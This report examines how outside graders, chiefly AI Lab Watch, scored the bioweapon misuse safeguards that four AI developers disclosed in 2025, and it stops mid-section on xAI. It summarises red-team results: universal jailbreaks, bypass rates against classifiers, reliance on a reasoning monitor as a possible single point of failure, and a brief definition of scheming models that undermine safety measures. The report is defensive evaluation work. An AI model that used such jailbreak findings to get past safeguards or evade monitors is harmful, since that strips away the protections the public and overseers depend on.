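# How outside scorecards rated the misuse safeguards that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI disclosed in 2025

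## What the developers disclosed in 2025 and who graded it

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI build the large AI models behind the chatbots Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Between May and August 2025, all four companies said publicly that their strongest models might help someone make a biological weapon, and that safeguards kept this risk acceptable. A misuse safeguard is a measure meant to stop people from using a model to cause serious harm. Outsiders have trouble judging these safeguards because the companies design them, test them and decide what to publish about them. Three graders tried to assess them: SaferAI, a research non-profit; AI Lab Watch, a one-person project; and the expert panel behind the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

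### From claims about ability to claims about safeguards

A developer can defend releasing a powerful model by showing either that the model lacks dangerous abilities or that safeguards contain any it may have. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, drew this distinction in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a late-summer 2025 post. He wrote that until three months earlier, the companies had relied on the claim that their models lacked dangerous abilities.

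That claim depends on tests. A company names a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it promises stronger safeguards, and measures each new model against it. Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released earlier that year, was far enough below the threshold to be released under the company's baseline protections.

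The claim about safeguards needs different evidence. A jailbreak (a prompt or technique that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse) does limited damage if the model cannot help much with a weapon. But if the model may be able to help, a reliable jailbreak undoes the argument for releasing it, so the developer has to show how the defences held up when skilled people attacked them, and that the defences run on all the traffic they are supposed to cover.

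Anthropic was the first to change its argument. On May 22, it announced tighter protections for Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, according to Crouse's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025). It released the companion model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the older ASL-2 standard, so it kept its claim about ability only for the weaker model. OpenAI followed on July 17 with ChatGPT Agent, a model that can browse the web and operate software for its user. OpenAI put the launch in its "High" category for biological and chemical ability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). It did the same for the reasoning model in GPT-5 on August 7 (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025).

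Neither company said that its model had reached the capability threshold. Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the new standard and said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model did not. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence and was taking a precautionary approach. But both companies stopped claiming that their models lacked the ability, and without that claim, the safety of the release depends on the safeguards.

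It is debatable how much of this reflects a change in the models. Anthropic gave some evidence that Opus 4 was a real advance. It did better than its predecessor on tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried before. But Stein-Perlman argued that the companies had never properly shown that the preceding generation (he names Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3-pro) lacked dangerous abilities. If he is right, part of the change in 2025 was that the companies became less willing to claim, without adequate evidence, that their models lacked such abilities.

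### The disclosures, May to August

The developers disclosed their safeguards in quite different kinds of documents. Anthropic published two reports devoted to its safeguards, the second of which was the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). OpenAI included a long chapter on safeguards in each system card, the document it publishes with a model to describe the model's tests and safeguards. Other companies call this document a model card, and "model report" here means either one.

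Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) on August 1. Deep Think is a version of Gemini built for extended reasoning. Citing the card, The Decoder reported that the model may have reached an "early warning" level for CBRN weapons, an alert that Google sets for its first CBRN threshold. But Stein-Perlman found almost nothing about safeguards in the card, and in its launch post, *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, Google mentioned "the implementation of planned mitigations" without describing them.

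xAI was late. It presented Grok 4 in an hour-long demonstration, which Axios covered in *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) on July 10. A week later there was still no model report, and xAI did not answer when Fortune (2025) asked whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied that the company had skipped safety testing. It had run tests for dangerous capabilities, he said, but he gave no results. Fortune also pointed out that Google and OpenAI had both released models that year ahead of their reports, so xAI was not alone in publishing late, though most rivals had released at least some safety information on their most powerful models.

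xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date August 20, about six weeks after the launch. According to Stein-Perlman, it was in August that xAI announced that Grok 4 had dangerous capabilities and required safeguards. For those six weeks the public could use the model without any published account of what it could do or what restrained it.

| Model | Document | What the company said about ability | Protection it claimed |
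|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 22) | Two reports on protections, May | Could not rule out that the model needs ASL-3 | Classifiers aimed at biological weapons, monitoring, vetted access, security for the model's weights |
| ChatGPT Agent (July 17) | System card, July 17 | "High" in biology and chemistry, as a precaution | Refusal training, two layers of automated checks on all traffic, account bans |
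| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 1) | Model card, August 1 | May have reached the early-warning level for CBRN, per The Decoder | "Planned mitigations"; almost no detail, per Stein-Perlman |
| GPT-5 (August 7) | System card, August 7 | "High" for the reasoning model, as a precaution | The ChatGPT Agent protections, plus controls on outside developers |
| Grok 4 (July) | Model card, August 20 | May have dangerous biological and chemical abilities, per Stein-Perlman | Refusals, and "filters" against biological and chemical weapons requests, per Stein-Perlman |

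### What the safeguards do

The innermost safeguard is refusal training, which acts on the model itself. OpenAI trained ChatGPT Agent to refuse every request for help with weapons and to withhold detailed, practical instructions on "dual-use" topics, meaning biology that can be used for both medicine and weapons.

Since users can sometimes persuade a model to act against its training, Anthropic and OpenAI add classifiers, separate models that check prompts or answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic defined which requests are prohibited, borderline and plainly harmless, then trained its classifiers on artificial examples of each. They check inputs and outputs during a conversation, and at launch they covered only biological weapons. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out anything related to biology and pass it to a slower reasoning model, which assesses how dangerous an answer is and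 determines whether the user may see it. In November, xAI described its filters in slightly more detail, for a later model. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), they screen incoming requests and reject certain classes, including bioweapons.

Usage monitoring takes place after the conversation. Anthropic runs stronger classifiers over past traffic. These can catch more because they don't have to produce a result within seconds, but they can't stop a conversation in progress. At OpenAI, automated systems and human experts look for people trying to build a biological threat, and the company bans their accounts and may notify the police. This was harder with GPT-5 because OpenAI also offered it through its API, the interface other firms use to build a model into their own products, so OpenAI may not know who the user is. The company therefore introduced a label that developers can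 use to distinguish their end users, which lets OpenAI block one user without cutting off the whole product.

Vetted access loosens the restrictions for people with a good reason to need restricted help. Anthropic exempts some organisations from its classifiers after checking their legitimacy, security and record as customers. OpenAI was still building such a programme in the summer of 2025. It planned to give approved life scientists detailed answers to dual-use questions while continuing to block help with weapons.

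Both companies also pay outsiders, through bug bounties, to find jailbreaks and promise to patch the ones they find. They worry most about the universal jailbreak, one technique that works on nearly every question in a field, because they expect attackers to need help over a long period. Anthropic expects a person without expertise to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and OpenAI assumes a similar span. If they are right, a single leaked fact matters little, and Anthropic explicitly does not try to hide commonly available items such as the chemical formula of sarin. A screenshot of a model answering one alarming question is therefore weak evidence against this kind of safeguard. Anthropic admits the assumption could be wrong, since someone might get a good plan in one short session and carry it out without further help.

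### Misuse through the service and misuse of stolen weights

All of these measures work only while the developer is running the model. A model's weights are the numbers it acquired in training, stored as files, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers. They can do so without classifiers or account monitoring, and can probably remove the refusals through further training. Stopping misuse therefore requires both policing the service and preventing theft of the weights.

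Anthropic calls its safeguards against misuse "deployment measures" and its protections against theft of the model weights "security controls". It listed more than 100 security controls. One requires a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems that store them. Because the files are so large, a thief would need a long time, or a conspicuous amount of traffic, to get them out.

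The distinction matters because a company can do well on one and badly on the other. A scorecard's "security" grade may cover only theft of the weights, and its "misuse" grade only the service. This report uses "misuse safeguards" to mean the measures that protect a model in service, and covers the security of the weights only where a grader has combined the two.

### Promises and evidence

The graders read two kinds of document. The first is the safety framework, a company's standing policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework and xAI's the Risk Management Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had such a policy by December 2025. All twelve promise some safeguards on deployed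 models, and nine set capability thresholds.

A framework sets out what a company promises to do, and the company can rewrite it. On May 14, eight days before it announced the protections for Opus 4, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also each allow themselves to weaken their protections if competitors do not protect their models comparably. Stein-Perlman did not find such a clause in xAI's framework, which was still a draft in early July.

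A model report is evidence about one model at one time. It can show whether a company kept its promise, and it can also describe good safeguards that no framework required. A company may have a strict framework but publish a report with little detail, or the reverse, so scorecards based on different documents can disagree without either being wrong.

The companies edited even their most detailed reports before publishing them. Anthropic describes its safeguards report as a redacted version of an internal one, with proprietary details, preliminary analyses and information useful to attackers removed. OpenAI describes its chapter as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which its own safety advisers used when they judged the protections sufficient. OpenAI showed government testers at the UK AI Security Institute more than it showed the public, including the text of its policy and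 the reasoning of its monitoring model. The graders had no such access, so a poor grade may mean either that a safeguard is weak or that the company wrote little about it.

### The graders

SaferAI is a non-profit research organisation that Siméon Campos founded in France. It specialises in risk management, which industries such as aviation and nuclear power use to keep accidents rare, and it also works on technical standards for the European Union's AI Act. SaferAI publishes its own ratings of safety frameworks and also supplied the analysis for the section on them in the Future of Life Institute's index. Agreement between the ratings and the index about the frameworks is therefore not independent confirmation.

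AI Lab Watch is Stein-Perlman's own project, and its scorecard reflects one person's judgement of what matters. In the post on safeguards, he called misuse through a company's service a relatively small problem, much smaller than stolen weights and models that pursue their own goals. He also thought that companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were doing "basically nothing on safety". He runs a smaller site, AI Safety Claims, about what the companies assert in their reports. He doesn't say in the post who pays for the work.

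The Future of Life Institute is the largest of the three and the most political. It organised the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and much of its money comes from cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, donated in 2021. In the summer 2025 edition of its index, the institute took the results as proof that voluntary pledges are inadequate, a conclusion that supports its case for regulation. Six outside reviewers assigned the grades, among them Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Sneha Revanur, whose youth organisation Encode campaigns for AI regulation. The institute also published the evidence the reviewers used, including companies' answers to a survey, so readers can check the grades against it.

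The institute stopped gathering that evidence on June 24, and the reviewers finished scoring in early July. Of the five disclosures in the table, only the one for Claude Opus 4 had appeared by then.

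## How AI Lab Watch scored misuse prevention

Stein-Perlman kept revising AI Lab Watch through the summer of 2025. His last scores date from September, after all five disclosures. Four of those disclosures came too late for the Future of Life Institute's reviewers to consider.

Stein-Perlman (2025) announced a new version of AI Lab Watch's scorecard in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* on May 26, four days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. He had redone the content from scratch that spring, and visitors could click on a company, a category or a single score for details. In the newsletter version, *I made a new safety scorecard*, he added that he might extend AI Safety Claims, which was still in beta, from companies' capability tests to their safeguards, now that one company had said its model's safety depended on them.

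### Seven categories and one total

AI Lab Watch covers Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek. Stein-Perlman listed things AI companies could do to improve safety, then collected public information on what each company was doing. He turned the list into criteria, grouped them into seven categories, and weighted each criterion and category.

The weights reflect both how much something currently matters for safety and how much the criteria reveal about a company. A serious problem can therefore carry a modest weight if outsiders can't see enough to tell a careful company from a careless one. Stein-Perlman warns that his criteria are incomplete and that some important variables are hard to measure.

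Risk assessment has the largest weight. It covers tests of whether a model has dangerous capabilities, or how close it is to having them. Next comes preparation for scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while undermining safety measures to gain power. Companies also earn credit for publishing safety research and helping outside researchers, for sharing information about incidents and risks, and for planning in case dangerous capabilities arrive soon and safety turns out to be hard. The other two categories are misuse prevention and preparation for extreme security.

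These were the four companies' scores on July 13, 2025. The last column shows Anthropic's score in each category multiplied by that category's weight.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | xAI | Points in Anthropic's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 11.9 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 0.6 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 0% | 9.5 |
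| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0.4 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 28% | 2.8 |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0.8 |
| Overall | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 3% | 27 |

### What a company has to do to score on misuse

For the misuse category, Stein-Perlman says companies should "prepare to prevent catastrophic misuse for deployments via API" once their models are capable of enabling catastrophic harm. This is narrower than the everyday sense of misuse, which includes smaller harms such as using a chatbot to write phishing emails.

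In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman uses "via API" for any access in which the developer keeps control of the weights and can apply safeguards. Under that definition, the category includes ordinary chatbots and fairly closely matches what this report calls misuse safeguards.

The misuse prevention category leaves out stolen weights, which belong under extreme security. Under that standard, a company should be preparing to protect its weights and code, by the time AI massively speeds up research and development, even against top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. The security that developers claimed in 2025 was mostly against criminals and other non-state thieves, which is at best a first step. A company's security score therefore mostly concerns thieves more powerful than the extremists who are feared to seek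 biological weapons.

### How little misuse counts in the total

Misuse prevention counts for 12% of the overall score, so Anthropic's 12% in that category added about 1.4 points to its total of 27%. If Anthropic had scored zero on misuse, it would still have ranked first, at 26%. A perfect misuse score would have raised its total to about 38%. A company that did everything Stein-Perlman wanted on misuse, and nothing else on his list, would have scored 12% overall, less than OpenAI's 17%.

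Most of the gap between the companies' overall scores comes from categories other than misuse prevention. Anthropic finished ten points ahead of OpenAI in July. Safety research accounts for 4.3 of those points, risk assessment for 3.2 and misuse prevention for 0.8. Google DeepMind finished almost four points ahead of OpenAI overall, but Stein-Perlman gave OpenAI a slightly higher score for misuse prevention, so the totals put those two companies in the wrong order on misuse safeguards.

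He explained in a footnote to the August post why he gave misuse a low priority. A developer only has to make sure that its model gives attackers nothing they couldn't get from openly published models, stolen models or models with weak safeguards, and companies largely know how to do this. He also expected everyone to notice that misuse was serious before it became catastrophic, so in the worst case companies could stop offering their models widely.

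The last of these reasons seems to me the weakest, because it assumes smaller incidents would come first as a warning. An attacker who succeeded with a biological weapon on the first attempt would give no warning. Readers who take that possibility seriously might want misuse to count for more.

Giving misuse a heavier weight would not have changed the order of the three labs unless it made up well over half of the total, at which point OpenAI would have overtaken Google DeepMind. If misuse had counted for 24% and the other categories had shrunk in proportion, the July totals would have been about 25% for Anthropic, 19% for Google DeepMind and 16% for OpenAI. These are lower than the actual totals because each lab scored worse on misuse than its average in the other categories. The category score is the only useful number on the scorecard for judging misuse safeguards.

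### What moved the scores between July and September

By September, three of the four misuse scores had gone up.

| Company | July 13 | September | Disclosures in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12% | 14% | None of the five main ones; its two reports came out in May |
| OpenAI | 5% | 9% | System cards for ChatGPT Agent (July 17) and GPT-5 (August 7) |
| Google DeepMind | 4% | 4% | Model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 1) |
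| xAI | 0% | 1% | Model card for Grok 4 (August 20) and a new safety framework |

Timing is the best evidence for what caused these changes, and it is strongest for OpenAI. The ChatGPT Agent card, with its long chapter on safeguards, came out four days after the July scores. According to Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*, a directory page listing the newsletter's issues, Stein-Perlman wrote about the card the week after the launch and had already added a page on it to AI Safety Claims. The GPT-5 card came out three weeks after the Agent card. The two cards are probably why his misuse score for OpenAI nearly doubled in that period.

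Google DeepMind also published a model card that summer for a model that might have dangerous capabilities, but the company's score stayed at 4%. Stein-Perlman had found almost nothing about safeguards in the card. The two cases suggest that he gave credit for describing safeguards and providing evidence about them, and little or none for stating that they existed.

xAI's single point is too small to interpret. The scores are rounded, so the underlying change could have been a small fraction of a point. Nor was he impressed by the company's new framework, which he called "dreadful" in the title of a newsletter issue.

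Anthropic's two extra points are harder to explain. Anthropic dates its report on deployment safeguards to May 2025, so Stein-Perlman could already have counted it in July. The company released Claude Opus 4.1 in August, which raised the same concern about biology, but I see nothing that ties the new score to that release. He may have changed his mind about evidence he already had.

In the September version of the site, Stein-Perlman gave four of the seven companies lower scores for safety research. Google DeepMind dropped from 56% to 52%, for example, and Meta from 28% to 25%. Companies can't take back published research over a summer, so he probably changed his criteria, his weights or his judgement of particular items. The two-point change on misuse could have the same cause, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a measured improvement in Anthropic's safeguards.

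These changes made little difference to the overall scores. At July's weights, OpenAI's four-point rise on misuse added less than half a point to its total, even though the company had published two system cards, including its most detailed public account yet of its safeguards against biological weapons.

### Why the best score is only 14%

In the August post, Stein-Perlman credited both Anthropic and OpenAI with decent evidence that their safeguards were fairly robust, though he thought neither had fully proved its case. Anthropic's score of 14% is therefore not a measure of how well he thought its safeguards worked.

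The word "prepare" explains much of this, because Stein-Perlman thinks almost all the risk comes from future models more powerful than those on sale in 2025. He cares about current practice largely because it shows whether companies are honest, transparent and on track for what comes later. On that view, a classifier that blocks most dangerous answers from Claude Opus 4 is progress, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic will be ready for a model that could help someone cause a far worse catastrophe.

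The scores in other categories fit this reading. In July the highest scores were 8% for preventing scheming and 5% for extreme security, both of which are about preparing for a danger that Stein-Perlman expects to grow. The best scores were much higher in categories where he mainly judges what companies already do or publish: 68% for safety research, 44% for risk assessment and 35% for sharing information. Misuse prevention, with a best score of 12%, belongs with the first group.

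AI Lab Watch says companies should be prepared "once models are capable" of enabling catastrophic harm, but by August 2025 all four developers had said that their best models might already be able to help someone make a biological weapon. If they were right to worry, the time for preparation was over, at least for biology, and the scorecard should have judged the safeguards already in use. Anthropic's score rose by only two points over the summer in which this warning became the industry's stated position. Either Stein-Perlman had a considerably worse kind of misuse in mind, or he thought the companies had much more to do even for their existing models.

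Limited disclosure also lowers the scores, because AI Lab Watch scores companies on public information. Google DeepMind's 4% may partly reflect how little its model card disclosed.

### The dispute over the numbers

When Stein-Perlman announced the scorecard on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw it mostly as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, the highest-scoring company, asked why the site then had so many numbers. The presentation seemed to him much more focused on scores than on information.

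Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers were much better than nothing and much better than any existing substitute. He knew of no good way to make them less prominent without losing their value, and said more cautious alternatives would leave out a lot of real information. One of the site's designers, who posts as habryka, also defended the numbers, writing that without them visitors would face a huge amount of prose. He said the table shows visitors where to look, usually where companies differ most or where a score is unusually high or low.

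Another commenter, Anders Lindström, liked the breakdown by company but called it silly "to give a score based on guesswork". When other users disagreed, he asked them what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant, and three months later nobody in the thread had answered.

Anthropic's 12% means that it earned 12% of the weighted credit available in the category. It doesn't measure the share of attacks that Anthropic blocks or the chance that its safeguards hold. This only partly answers Lindström's question, because Stein-Perlman also decides what earns credit and how much. He says on the site that the weights and the scores on particular criteria are "largely judgment calls", and that he endorses "the words more than the numbers".

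I think Lindström goes too far in calling this guesswork. The scores are based on public documents, so a reader can check a score against the text behind it and disagree. His objection holds for small differences. One person's judgement, rounded to a whole percentage, can't establish that OpenAI's 5% in July was better than Google DeepMind's 4%. The September gap, 9% against 4%, is more believable, because in the meantime OpenAI had published two detailed accounts of its safeguards and Google DeepMind almost nothing about its own.

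### The end of the scorecard

In September 2025, Stein-Perlman added a notice that he was no longer maintaining the site but might return to it or hand it to someone else. The newsletter stopped the same month, after an issue on the companies' lobbying over regulation. Nine months later, Reletter still listed that issue as the latest.

The September scores, which came after that summer's disclosures, are therefore the last he gave. When xAI described its filters in slightly more detail in the Grok 4.1 model card that November, its misuse score stayed at 1% because nobody was updating it.

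## A company-by-company review of the safeguard claims

On his second site, AI Safety Claims, and in accompanying posts in the summer of 2025, Stein-Perlman compared each company's conclusions about its models with the evidence it had made public. This comparison addressed whether Anthropic had good grounds for saying that its safeguards made Claude Opus 4 safe to release, which a category score of 14% doesn't measure. In a July post, *ChatGPT Agent* (2025), he described the site as a reference work for AI safety professionals. As far as he knew, nobody else was collecting companies' tests for dangerous capabilities together with their plans for responding to them.

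### Checking a claim against its evidence

His method has three steps. He first finds the company's claim, for example that a model can't meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. He then lists the evidence the company offers. Finally, he looks for the company's explanation of why these results support its conclusion and what results would have led it to a different one.

In June 2025, Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* applied this test to reports on dangerous capabilities from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Most of them failed at the third step. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous CBRN capabilities, but shared only the model's scores on six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic cleared Claude Sonnet 4 and repeatedly pointed out that it was weaker than Opus 4, which doesn't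 rule out its being dangerous.

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model. OpenAI claimed that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but not yet there. Its evidence for o3 was four tests of knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI thought the test was nearing saturation, the point at which good and better models get similar scores. According to Stein-Perlman, o3 matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain why a model with those scores couldn't meaningfully help a novice, or what score would have shown that it could.

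There may be a good explanation for the gap between o3's scores and OpenAI's conclusion. In July, OpenAI asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to try ChatGPT Agent with its refusals removed. They thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience, but that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement. The model also made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. A similar argument could have explained the gap if OpenAI had made it for o3 and shown how common such mistakes were.

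Whether the models beat experts also depends on which experts they are compared with. On a test of tacit knowledge, meaning practical knowledge that doesn't appear in papers, every model OpenAI tested beat the 80th-percentile PhD scientist (63%), but none reached the experts' consensus score (80%). On a test of repairing faulty laboratory protocols, OpenAI originally reported 43% for a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, just above the median expert's 42%. After OpenAI did more to exclude answers the model could have looked up, o3 scored below the median. The lower score weakens Stein-Perlman's evidence on one of the four tests, though OpenAI should still have explained what the scores meant.

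Three months after releasing o3, OpenAI made the opposite decision about ChatGPT Agent and treated it as "High" capability, although the two scored about the same on most of OpenAI's tests. Testers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, did find ChatGPT Agent better at tasks that require finding and combining many sources. OpenAI reasoned that a series of small improvements can bring a model over the threshold. That is a sensible reason for caution, but it also suggests that no particular score explains why the two decisions differed.

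Poor testing can make a claim that a model lacks some ability look stronger than it is. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it as about 0.72 after giving the model several attempts at each task. Meta concluded from low scores that its models weren't much use for cyberattacks. When other researchers repeated the tests with better methods, one set of scores rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman admits that he cherry-picked such examples, because companies don't publish enough about their methods for a systematic check.

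One commenter on the June essay thought very high thresholds were defensible because existing tests don't measure the long memory and continuous learning that real projects require. If so, the tests are weak evidence of either danger or safety, and a company can't rely on them to show that a model is safe. In his own comment, Stein-Perlman asked "So what?" and answered that he didn't know. He doubted that test results would change companies' safeguards or release decisions much.

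*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* examined the claims companies were making about their safeguards by August 2025. It concluded that some companies' protections against misuse seemed adequate when switched on, but that it was unclear whether they were always on. It judged other companies' protections opaque and dubious.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's policy requires it to make a dangerous model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" it. In its safeguards report, Anthropic interpreted this to mean that it must identify the most likely routes to a CBRN weapon and put significant obstacles in the way. It considered stricter readings, which would require it to cover every route or stop every attack, but rejected them as disproportionate. It also said that nobody could yet quantify the risk with confidence. Anthropic therefore claims only that universal jailbreaks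 have become much harder to find and use, not that misuse is impossible.

The main evidence comes from a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. By Anthropic's estimate, each of those four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. In an earlier study, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that drew out nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

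Anthropic acknowledges that it obtained these results with earlier classifiers, and that the ones protecting Opus 4 may be easier to beat because they are smaller and set to block fewer harmless requests. It therefore ran automated tests on the new classifiers. They blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 examples made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions. They also blocked 98.3% of a collection of attacks from Anthropic's bug bounty, compared with 93.1% for the older system, which had withstood thousands of hours of attack. This is good evidence that the new classifiers are no worse against known attacks, but weaker evidence about attackers who study the new system and adapt.

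Anthropic's classifiers blocked 64.6% of the questions in one public biology benchmark and 72.3% in another. These rates look worse than they are, because the benchmarks leave out the most hazardous questions for safety reasons, and Anthropic didn't expect to block everything in them. The classifiers blocked 100% of the questions from Anthropic's own trial of planning a biological attack.

Anthropic also argues that jailbreaks make a model less useful. It counted the key details in jailbroken answers and in answers from a model without safeguards, and says the latter scored "consistently much higher". In its own table, though, the jailbroken answers did better on the second question, averaging 4.8 points to 4.4. The model without safeguards scored higher on the other seven, by as much as 3.6 points, but Anthropic thinks this was largely because testers moved on as soon as they had a passing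 answer, which a real attacker would not have to do.

In the report, Anthropic forecasts that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak will be available on at most one day in every five to ten. At those rates, people could defeat the classifiers on about 37 to 73 days a year. Anthropic gives reasons for optimism, such as a test in which retraining on older attacks cut the success rate of later ones from 11% to 0.53%, but it doesn't show how it arrived at the forecast.

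The timing of the days when jailbreaks work also matters. Anthropic assumes that an attacker needs weeks or months of help. If jailbreaks last a day each and are far apart, the attacker has to keep finding new ones. But 37 days in a row would fit the same forecast and might be long enough. Anthropic says it can often fix a weakness in one to ten days, but a more fundamental one could take weeks or months, so a long lapse in protection is plausible. However, it says it would consider more burdensome measures if jailbreaks turned out to be far more common than expected.

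Stein-Perlman judged Anthropic's evidence the best of the four companies' but short of a full safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable. He didn't list what was missing, but strong candidates are an explanation of the forecast and an answer to his question about whether the safeguards are always on. Anthropic concedes that if its output classifiers went down and the model kept answering, the result would be somewhat worse than a period with a universal jailbreak. It expects this to be rare but gives no figure for how often the classifiers fail.

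Users could at least see that a filter was running. One reader of the August essay said Claude Opus stopped mid-sentence while discussing a fictional galactic empire, just after the words "biological monitoring". He guessed that genetically engineered characters in the story had triggered the biology filter.

### OpenAI

In the ChatGPT Agent system card, OpenAI made a bolder claim than Anthropic's, writing that with the safeguards in place, users "cannot cause severe harm" by the routes in its threat model. Its evidence can support only the weaker claim it made later in the same document. There it accepted that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after launch, but considered the risk small enough because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, and OpenAI would ban people who looked for them and could patch the jailbreaks quickly.

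OpenAI tested each layer of protection separately:

| Layer | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Prompts by experienced testers with PhDs relevant to biosafety | 87.9% safe answers |
| Refusal training | Borderline and high-risk prompts resembling real traffic | 96.9% safe answers |
| Fast topic classifier | Prompts and answers representing real traffic | Caught 96.0% of biology content |
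| Reasoning monitor | Hard cases, including jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version | Caught 83.8% of dangerous content |

Multiplying the failure rates would not give a valid rate for the whole system, because the prompts differ from row to row and an attack that gets past the refusals may also be more likely to get past the monitor. OpenAI chose hard material for several of these tests, so the figures probably understate performance on ordinary traffic. The monitor's caution also leads to false alarms, and about 35% of the content it flagged in its test was harmless.

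Attacks on the complete ChatGPT Agent system give a better idea of its strength. Sixteen specialists made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's threshold for biological risk. OpenAI says it fixed each of those or decided on review that the content was allowed. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested the system for 40 hours and found three partial weaknesses. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning, which could become a single point of failure. However, it judged ChatGPT Agent more resistant than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

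The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI patched them all. According to OpenAI, the institute could use versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and OpenAI selectively disabled some protections for it. An ordinary user without that access might not have found any of the attacks. The patches also don't show that new attacks would be hard to find, as Stein-Perlman pointed out in his July post, and the institute had not yet tested the updated system at launch. He thought the shakiest assumption in OpenAI's case was that users wouldn't be able to jailbreak the system persistently.

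He also doubted that bans would work, because people can open several accounts. OpenAI says it takes measures against repeat offenders. In a two-day trial, its system flagged every active tester for human review, and staff banned their accounts. The trial is good evidence that OpenAI can spot people who repeatedly ask for dangerous biology, but it doesn't show how often a banned person can come back unnoticed.

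OpenAI's weakest evidence is a study of novices, which it cites to show that people can't gain much by collecting dangerous information piece by piece over several sessions. People without a biology background took 60-minute quizzes about producing anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin, with and without ChatGPT Agent. Average scores on abrin were 50.5% with the model and 44.7% without it, and on anthrax they were 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it. OpenAI found that the benefit didn't exceed a benchmark for a large effect, but this doesn't rule out a moderate one. An hour-long quiz is also a poor substitute for the weeks or months of persistent use that OpenAI itself expects an attacker to need.

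OpenAI published another outside result for GPT-5. SecureBio found that the reasoning model, with its safeguards on, refused every prompt in SecureBio's longer biology tasks and in those that have the model use tools. SecureBio designed these tasks to measure ability, so the refusals show that the safeguards respond to dangerous work, but not how well they withstand a determined jailbreaker.

### Google DeepMind

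According to the August essay, Google DeepMind uses classifiers, but its report on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think didn't specify that they block dangerous answers and offered no evidence of how robust they were. Stein-Perlman cites no success rate, hours of attack or number of jailbreaks, so the check stops at the second step and can't assess whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

Google DeepMind may still have had good safeguards. A week before the Deep Think card came out, Stein-Perlman judged OpenAI's work on ChatGPT Agent, from ability tests to planning, roughly equal to Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's.

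### xAI

xAI offered a little more than Google DeepMind, but its claims were harder to believe. It said it had deployed "filters" against biological and chemical weapons abuse without explaining what they were or how well they worked. It also said that even without filters its models refused almost all harmful requests, answering 0% by default and 1% with a jailbreak.

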